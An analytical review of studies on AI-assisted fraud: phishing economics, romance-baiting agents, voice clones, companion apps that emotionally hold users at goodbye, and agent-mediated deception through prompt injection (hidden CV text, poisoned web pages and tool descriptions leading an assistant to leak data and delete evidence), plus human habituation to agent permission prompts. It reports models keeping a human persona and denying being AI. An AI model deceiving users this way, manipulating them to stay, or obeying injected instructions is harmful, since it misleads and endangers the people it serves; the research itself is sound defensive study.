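Under the less favourable assumptions, automated spear phishing for small sums is a poor way to make money. The figures are very rough, because a company's payment system may be worth thousands of times the $136 payoff, and because only the first attacker to build the tool bears the development cost. Someone who buys or copies it would break even far sooner. The model also leaves out the time attackers spend turning a click into money, which can involve long conversations with the victim.

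The paper's claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable calls for more caution. The model assumes that human experts spend 30 minutes on each recipient, but the human email that achieved a 54% click rate was a single text sent to the whole group. Spread over 24 people, half an hour comes to 75 seconds each, close to the one minute the model allows for AI. The researchers point out that human experts would need much more time for a varied group of targets, but the study did not test such a group.

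Human help added little to the AI's results. The fully automated AI emails drew 14 clicks, as did the AI emails that researchers checked first. The researchers corrected the background research for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%, mostly by changing a word or two. Checking an email took about a minute even when it needed no changes, so an attacker would probably do better to spend that minute sending more emails.

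### Security companies' figures and newer models

Security companies publish more recent comparisons, but their figures are weaker evidence. According to SecurityWeek, the training company Hoxhunt found AI spear phishing 31% less effective than its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The trend is plausible and fits the trials by Heiding's group. But a company that sells training against phishing benefits from alarming results, and relative figures don't show how many people clicked or whether the two kinds of email went to similar people. The reported "55% improvement" is also the sum of 31 and 24. If the human experts' performance had stayed the same, the AI's improvement would be 80%.

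Companies also repeat figures without their context. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* cites the software company Kaseya as saying that AI-generated phishing emails have a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for standard malicious messages. Heiding's trial had the same two percentages, which represented 14 of 26 volunteers and 3 of 26.

No published experiment appears to have measured click rates for emails written by the leading models of late 2025 or 2026. Most studies published in 2026 used models from 2024 or small open ones, partly because trials take so long to run and publish. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that AI-generated phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. A sample of that size gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 18%.

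Newer models would probably do better than the Braunschweig system, especially at researching targets. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a small group of consenting participants, it produced better profiles than their own models had. There was room to improve, since emails that a person wrote from the same kind of public information, with seven minutes per target, got more than twice as many clicks as the system's.

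## AI agents that hold conversations, imitate voices and build trust

Unlike a single phishing email, an AI agent can respond to a target's doubts, because it reads each reply and writes the next message to suit it. If the target asks why the "IT technician" is calling from an unknown number, the agent can offer an explanation. It can also drop the subject for a week and return to it after several friendly chats about football.

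A human swindler can do all this too, but people get tired, forget what targets have told them and can manage only a limited number of conversations at once. An agent can keep notes on every target and run as many conversations as its owner can pay for. When Heiding and colleagues estimated the profit from AI phishing, they left out the time attackers spend turning a click into money, and an agent could do much of that work.

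Long conversations also make it harder for targets to protect themselves by paying attention. In a fraud that lasts weeks, nearly every message is harmless on its own, and the request for money eventually comes from someone who seems to be a friend. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were being defrauded.

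### Why scammers turn most people away

Conversations take time and money, so scammers have to choose whom to talk to. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this constraint to explain why scammers mentioned Nigeria even though many people already associated it with fraud and the scammers could presumably have named another country. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

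Herley argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but a person has to conduct the long exchange that follows each reply. A ridiculous story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay.

In his model, a share *d* of the population would pay if approached. Each of these people brings the scammer a net gain *G*, and each conversation with anyone else wastes a cost *C*. The scammer ranks everyone by how promising they look and works down the list. Let *t* be the share of potential victims he reaches and *f* the share of everyone else he approaches. His average profit per person in the population is

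*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

Going further down the list raises both *t* and *f*, but the names become less and less promising. Profit is highest where the next few names bring in just enough to cover the conversations they waste, which happens when

increase in *t* ÷ increase in *f* = [(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*] × (*C* ÷ *G*)

The right-hand side is a threshold that sets how selective the scammer should be. In numbers of people, he should stop when the next names on the list would waste more than *G* ÷ *C* conversations per victim. If a victim brings in $2,000 and a wasted conversation costs $20, he breaks even at 100 wasted conversations per victim. If a wasted conversation costs $0.20, he breaks even at 10,000.

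Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would pay. The threshold is then 9,999 × 20 ÷ 2,000, or about 100, when a wasted conversation costs $20, and about 1 when it costs $0.20. The table shows the effect in a population of a million, which contains 100 potential victims. It uses Herley's example of a scammer who ranks a random potential victim above a random other person 90% of the time. The middle row is calculated from the same curve.

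| Cost of a wasted conversation | Threshold | Victims, out of 100 | Wasted conversations | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 5 | 290 | About $4,600 |
| $2 | 10 | 36 | 14,700 | About $42,000 |
| $0.20 | 1 | 82 | 182,000 | About $127,000 |

Making conversations 100 times cheaper gives this scammer about 16 times as many victims and over 600 times as many wasted conversations. Most of the extra messages therefore go to people who will never pay but still have to read, doubt and delete them. At $0.20 per conversation, the scammer could talk to everyone without losing money, since the 100 victims would bring in $200,000 and the other conversations would cost $199,980.

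If conversations took little human effort, scammers would also have no reason to screen out doubters with ridiculous stories. They would do better with a plausible opening, and the public would lose one of the easiest warning signs to spot.

A small budget would also limit a scammer less. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim. At $0.20 per attempt, he can make 50,000 attempts, and that risk practically disappears. With more attempts, he would also learn which people are worth approaching, which is hard when victims are rare.

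In Herley's model, variety also protects people. In one example, a scammer attacks 34% of potential victims when the same scam would work on all of them, but only about 2% when they are split into 20 equal groups that each need a different scam. An agent that found out what each person wanted and adapted its story could undo much of this protection, because one operation would cover all 20 groups.

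The $0.20 is only an illustration, however, and cheaper conversations do not make stolen money easier to collect. Herley notes that to empty bank accounts, scammers must recruit and manage people who move the money. Competing scammers would also approach the same potential victims, and an operation that contacts 182,000 strangers is easier to notice than one that contacts 300.

### A week of conversation with an AI

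Romance-baiting fraud depends almost entirely on conversation. The scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these frauds from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where much of the workforce has been trafficked. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five fraud victims and 145 insiders, most of whom were trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, then handed the victims over to senior staff, who took the money.

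The workers filter targets much as Herley's model predicts. In the first few conversations they find out a person's age, job, family background and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could build trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person and the other an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers did not know an AI was involved. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers allowed only platonic conversation. The agent kept summaries of earlier chats, waited a little before replying and started conversations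 itself. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. About 46% of them (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human partner. The volunteers also trusted the AI more on an average of several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust but less certain for how reliable each partner seemed. They sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

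The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. They lacked a real scammer's months of practice and did not work under threat of violence. The result therefore shows that an AI can be more engaging than a briefly trained person, but not that it can outperform a professional scammer. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the tool regardless of who recommended it.

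The gap in compliance is also uncertain because there were so few people. The p-value would be 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human's request also complied with the AI's, but 0.18 if none of them did. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. If the two had seemed equally human, only about 11 people would have guessed correctly, so most volunteers must have had some clue. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know the truth, but hindsight alone would not help anyone pick the right partner. During the week, the volunteers had no reason to think of AI as the explanation for what they noticed. Wash found a very similar difficulty with phishing emails.

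Some volunteers were suspicious. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. In a separate test, the researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then put five such questions to them, 20 times each. The models never disclosed that they were AI. Newer models may behave differently, but a denial is poor evidence that the other party is human.

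Like the victims, software that checks messages one at a time has trouble recognizing a romance scam in its early stages. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues that stopped before any request for money. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparable set of tax scams but only 2% of these dialogues, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. In the early weeks of a romance scam, the scammer asks about the victim's day rather than making the threats found in a tax scam.

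### Copied voices and telephone calls

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of them. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of comparisons. They recognized AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60% of cases. The 80% figure matters more for a fraudster imitating a relative, because a parent who hears a daughter crying will wonder whether it is her and probably won't consider whether the voice is AI-generated.

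*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) tested clones made with cheap tools and little recorded speech. Listeners tended to label the clones human. In similar experiments, people have judged AI-generated faces to be more human than real ones, but these listeners did not judge AI voices in general that way.

Fraudsters don't always need to imitate a particular person, since most people don't know what their bank's staff sound like. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, in clips of about 10 to 15 seconds. Hired speakers recorded half of the clips, and ordinary commercial AI voices read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion,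 but the scripts gave the AI voices the same "uhs" and "ums" as the human speakers.

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that listeners could not tell AI voices from human ones, and report a d′ of about 0. That does not fit the reported accuracy of 37.5%, which, with equal numbers of AI and human clips, implies a pooled d′ of −0.64 or lower. Such a value would mean that listeners heard a difference but interpreted it backwards. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so listeners may have been misled because the two people sounded stiff reading a scam script aloud. The result is a reason not to trust one's ear, but the exact percentage could change with different speakers.

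Practice may not make people much better at detecting AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but not how well they could tell it from real speech. The researchers hope that longer, more specialized training could teach people to use the differences their brains already register. Even then, people answering the phone won't have been told, as listeners in these experiments are, that some voices are artificial.

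Telephone fraudsters usually have to answer questions, which a recording cannot do. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system for vishing, or phishing by telephone, that held whole conversations without human help. In the study, 240 people played a company secretary, using a sheet of public and confidential information about a fictitious firm. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless, such as a courier asking for an address. In the third, the caller tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number.

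The researchers varied how much they warned people beforehand. They told the first group only to be professional. They told the middle groups that secretaries should protect confidential information, some with examples and some without. They told the last group that the firm had already suffered such attacks by telephone. Bhatti and colleagues write that the agents extracted sensitive information "at substantial rates".

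The role-play probably made participants more forthcoming than they would be at work, because the password was fictitious and nobody could lose a job. The participants were also an unusual group, since 781 of the 1,099 people who signed up dropped out and everyone had agreed in advance to take part in studies that might involve deception. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can hold a plausible call than of how often real secretaries would give away a password.

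### Keeping someone who wants to leave

Targets can end most frauds by ending the conversation, so fraudsters benefit from anything that keeps people talking. Some of the best evidence on this comes from AI companions, which are legal apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support through chat. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most of them gain when people stay longer.

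De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. People said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The researchers then had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages and then said it was leaving.

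On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The audit can't show whether the companies intended this. Some apps let users create their own characters, and a language model playing a clingy character may object to a goodbye even if nobody designed it to.

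To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a randomly chosen type of reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
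| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm (described in words) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| The user is leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Hinting at something unsaid worked best, because it made people curious. Some of the other tactics made people angry enough to reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed longer.

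Many people stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone kept writing after one of these replies. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered courteously, sometimes even after the companion had "grabbed" them. These people knew they were talking to software, and someone who believes they are talking to a bank employee or a lonely friend may find it even harder to leave abruptly.

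The extra time averaged at most 82 seconds, but a telephone scammer may need only another minute to repeat the request. The same tactics could backfire over several weeks, because in a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues they also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Each person in the goodbye experiment met a tactic only once, whereas someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may well get used to it.

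### What criminals were doing with AI in 2025

A worker who pastes a victim's message into a chatbot and copies out the reply is using AI as a writing aid, and still decides whom to pursue, what to ask for and when. An agent that ran the fraud would make those decisions itself. This difference matters for Herley's model because an agent could remove most of the labour from a wasted conversation, whereas a writing aid only makes each worker somewhat faster.

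Insiders mostly described AI as a writing aid. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of them about AI, and all said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish messages, translate them into languages such as Arabic or Portuguese, and draft replies from the chat history. They also used face swaps on brief video calls to support their false identities. Fewer than 35% of the insiders mentioned anything closer to automation, such as generating opening messages or helping one worker answer several victims at once. None reported an AI that built trust on its own or ran a whole fraud.

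The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Where that is true, AI has not yet made conversations that bring in no money any cheaper, so the syndicates have little reason to approach many more people. The insiders also considered the final stage, when the victim sends money, too important to leave to a machine.

These interviews are more than a year old, and price changes since then may have altered the calculation. The method would also tend to miss the most automated operations, because the researchers found most of their insiders through charities and survivor networks, and a fraud run by AI agents would leave few survivors to interview.

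Official loss figures combine all uses of AI. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 22,364 complaints "reporting AI-related information", with losses of $893,346,472. The AI label can apply to any type of crime, and investment fraud accounts for most of the losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
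| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, as in the MacEwan case. The romance category includes calls, often using a cloned voice, in which a relative seems to be in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related calls of this kind, much less than the investment losses.

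The $893 million could be too low, because victims cannot report AI they did not notice. The FBI argues that many do not realize how far AI was involved, and points out that total investment losses were far larger than the AI-related part. But that gap could equally mean that most investment fraud involved no AI. The $893 million could also be too high. It includes the full loss in each complaint, even if AI supplied only a profile picture, and it might include losses to a fake fund that advertised an "AI trading robot" but used no AI.

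The breakdowns are also rough. The crime types in the AI tables add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. For AI-related losses that also involved cryptocurrency, one table lists $659 million and another $742 million. The data also can't show a trend, at least for older people, because the FBI has no AI figures for that group from 2023 or 2024.

People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered $352 million, or 39%, of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. This does not show that older people are easier to deceive, since they often have more savings to lose. It also does not show that AI makes fraud against them worse, because complainants over 60 lost an average of $208,000 across all investment fraud, with or without AI.

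Experiments with older people have barely examined conversation. Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study. A trial in which an agent befriended older people for a month would be far more informative, but also much harder to justify to an ethics board. Gressel's team limited its experiment to seven days partly because it did not want volunteers to become attached to a fictitious person.

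## Deception through a person's own AI assistant

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to choose the best of five job applicants. One applicant has hidden an instruction in her CV, in invisible text, for any language model that reads it to praise her education. The assistant follows the instruction and recommends her. The manager gets this bad advice from a source he chose himself, without receiving a message from a stranger or clicking a link.

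Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, use the term "agent-mediated deception" for attacks in which the attacker manipulates an AI assistant, which then passes the deception on to its user. The assistant is the person's own, unlike the fake agents that ask for account access. An unexpected email gives people some reason to ask whether it is safe, but once they have delegated a task, they mostly want to know whether it is done.

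Noticing something odd in an assistant's work may also help less than noticing it in a phishing email. Odd details in emails led Wash's experts to suspect fraud, but the more familiar explanation for an assistant's odd output is that AI makes mistakes. Checking the work is also harder than ringing an email's supposed sender, because it may mean redoing part of the task.

### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

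Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most used AI often, and 89% had a degree. Each person did three of nine simulated tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and every task contained an attack. For example:

- In a job application task, hidden text on a web page made the assistant write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter.
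- In a medical task, hidden text made it report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- In an email task, a message made it send personal information to the attacker and then delete the evidence.
- In a travel task, an altered description of one of its tools made it add $10 to a competitor's fare.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and asked people who gave either answer what had seemed wrong. In the group that had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Across all participants, including those who got stronger warnings, 14.1% noticed something.

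These percentages are probably shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. One of its tables lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, which fits the 14.1% if each person had three chances to notice one. The paper also gives the group sizes for the three kinds of warning as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set matches the overall 14.1%.

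A simulated task can show that people often accept manipulated work when nothing makes them doubt it. It measures carelessness less well, because some of the attacks left little to notice. A person can check a questionnaire score by adding up the answers, but cannot tell from two fares side by side that one is $10 too high. There was also no comparison group with an honest assistant, so it is unknown how many people would have found ordinary output "unusual". Without that figure, researchers cannot use signal detection theory, as phishing studies do, to separate people's ability to spot manipulation from their general caution.

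Participants also had no real patient, applicant or inbox to protect, and the tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task. They might check more carefully at work, or less carefully after months of good results. The researchers had compromised the assistant before the experiment began, so the experiment does not measure how often real attackers manage to compromise one.

Li and colleagues also report a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, in the paper's sample questionnaire, people give this rating just after they are told about the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire used the same order, the rating does not show that participants recognized the danger during the task.

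### Experts and the six failure modes

Technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants, 6.8% compared with 9.6% in the group with only a disclaimer. When the assistant recommended a malicious software package in one coding task, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. In another coding task, 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the assistant's work but assumed it had worked honestly.

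The evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable is weak, but technical knowledge gave no visible protection. The percentages for non-experts in the two coding tasks are consistent with 3 and 5 people out of 37, so a few different answers could have removed the gap between experts and non-experts. However, the gap was in the same direction with all three kinds of warning, and people with a master's degree or doctorate also noticed fewer attacks than those with less education (4.6% compared with 10.7%).

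From participants' comments, the researchers identified six ways in which people failed:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** they concentrated so hard on the task that they had no attention left for security.
- **Partial verification:** they checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- **Utility override:** they accepted a risk because the assistant was so useful.
- **Transparency preference:** they took a security warning as a sign that the system was trustworthy.
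- **Algorithmic adherence:** they assumed that an assistant that performs well must also be safe.
- **Vigilance degradation:** they became less careful after good experiences.

The paper argues that these patterns reinforce each other in sequence, from enthusiasm to lighter checking to complete reliance. The comments illustrate each pattern, but they came from different people after a single session, so they cannot establish that one pattern leads to the next.

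The link between trust and noticing attacks is also hard to interpret. People who put little trust in an assistant's output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. They rated their trust after the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered it. The paper's results for trust measured beforehand conflict. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI, but another table shows almost the same detection rate for people with low and high initial trust.

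### Warnings that reassured people

The second group saw a small reminder beside each of the assistant's answers and noticed 20.0% of attacks. For the third group, a dialog interrupted the task when the output was suspicious, and people had to acknowledge it before going on. They noticed 25.0%. Even with a dialog that pointed to a problem, people therefore missed three quarters of the attacks. The dialog helped most when the output was easy to check:

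| Warning | All tasks | Cover letter | Web search | Email | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| Dialog that interrupts | 25.0% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 15% |

Each of the dialog's single-task figures probably comes from about 20 people. A real detector would also interrupt people over harmless output, and they might learn to dismiss its dialogs.

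People who saw a warning, either a reminder or a dialog, but still missed the attack often said they trusted AI assistants more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have concluded that somebody was watching for danger on their behalf. The training page in the Swiss phishing trial reassured some employees in a similar way.

### Automation bias

Researchers studied excessive trust in machines long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring work, automation bias has led people to miss problems that a system failed to flag and to follow wrong advice from a system.

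One way to measure automation bias is to let people answer a question, then show them wrong advice and count how often they give up a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, explains that this method separates automation bias from other errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare the US public with West Point cadets. The public switched to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%.

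These rates are far lower than the share of attacks people missed with the compromised assistants. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that people in the switching experiment already had their own answer when the advice contradicted it, while someone who delegates a whole task may never form one.

The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. This fits the table, where the dialog helped much more with a cover letter than with an itinerary.

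In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, visibly failed or contained a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. An attacker has a strong reason to make the code appear to work.

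### Requests for permission

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with it, so many agents prompt the user for approval before acting. A coding agent may show a command before running it, with buttons to allow it once, always allow it or refuse. These prompts are frequent, look alike and nearly always concern harmless actions, the same conditions in which people habituate to warnings.

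Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 720 would have required the user's permission. An automated reviewer checked those 720 instead and rejected 7. A person answering the prompts would therefore have seen about 100 for each one the reviewer rejected.

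Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks many users click through reflexively, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

But a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If only 1 request in 100 should be refused, a person who read every prompt and made no mistakes would approve 99%. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

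Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. Of the 16 people sampled for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully.

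Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write may not check the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code cannot replace checking the actions, because a command that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished program.

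Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents tended to be less cautious. Among them, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but those are rough measures of experience.

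### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The best evidence of inattention comes from an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could fatigue or a growing belief that the test was harmless. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from those who did not.

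Repetition during the session explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or cared little about a computer that was not theirs. The students in the app store experiment did far better at first, but they had just passed a quiz on what to refuse. Anthropic published its result to support replacing most of these prompts with automated review, so an independent replication would be valuable.

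People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused those seven 60% of the time and still allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time. They were also selective among the seven, with 88% of people approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approving a public post about the trip.

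Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, unwanted actions were common, and the participants' only task was to supervise the agent. Some participants may also have been happy with an extra they had not requested, such as $12 travel insurance, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited part of this group separately after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable. One possible explanation is that setting the rules made people feel protected, as the warnings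 did in the study by Li and colleagues.

### When approving without reading makes sense

Approving requests without reading them can be reasonable if errors are rare and easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, Claude reviewed nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers and classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

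Experienced users of Claude Code seem to supervise it differently from new users. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

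The interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger, though. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards and tended to approve requests with less scrutiny.

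Herley's method of comparing the effort a precaution takes with the harm it prevents gives a rough idea of when reading prompts is worthwhile. Participants who decided on every action in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds per prompt. If about one request in 100 were bad, as in OpenAI's count, a person would spend around 14 minutes on prompts for each bad request. Someone who caught 60% of the bad requests would spend about 23 minutes for each one caught. Reading is therefore worthwhile if the average bad action would take longer than that to repair. This is true of deleting a company's customer records, but not of overwriting a draft that has a recent backup.

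Some errors cause serious damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs, because people don't report the times they approved an action without reading the prompt and nothing went wrong.

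The 0.8% figure describes ordinary use, but an attacker who has compromised an assistant can choose an irreversible action, such as sending private files to a stranger. A person may sensibly approve edits to a backed-up project without reading them, but should be much more cautious about approving anything that sends data elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show more clearly whether an action can be undone, which would help people distinguish these cases. It also advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

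## Defences that ask less of human attention

Phishing training tries to make people more careful with every message. Other defences make a single prompt hard to answer without reading, or remove the need to read it. Warnings that change their appearance or look unlike routine notifications slow habituation, but people can still click at once. A stricter design disables the risky button until the person has dealt with the important text.

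### Dialogs that hold back the risky button

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several dialogs that users could refuse immediately but could accept only after waiting for an animation, sweeping the mouse across the key text or retyping it. In the first experiment, people hired to review online games reached a site that seemed to need Microsoft's Silverlight software. The installation dialog, which 2,277 people saw, named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

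With a plain dialog, 63% of people installed the software when the name was correct and 61% when it was misspelled. When people had to retype the name, 60% installed the software with the correct name and 32% installed it with the misspelled one. Retyping therefore roughly halved dangerous installations while barely reducing safe ones.

Noticing the publisher's name did not always stop people from installing the suspicious software. Of the 31 people who saw the retyping design and installed it, 23 could later pick out the misspelled publisher from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the error and gone ahead often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe.

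Printing the name in yellow on black also worked surprisingly well, with 39% installing the suspicious software. But repetition removed this advantage in another experiment, in which 872 people answered the same dialog repeatedly until its text changed and told them to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% of those with a plain dialog and 15% of those with yellow text pressed "No" the first time. Between 44% and 74% did with the designs that held back the button, and retyping again worked best.

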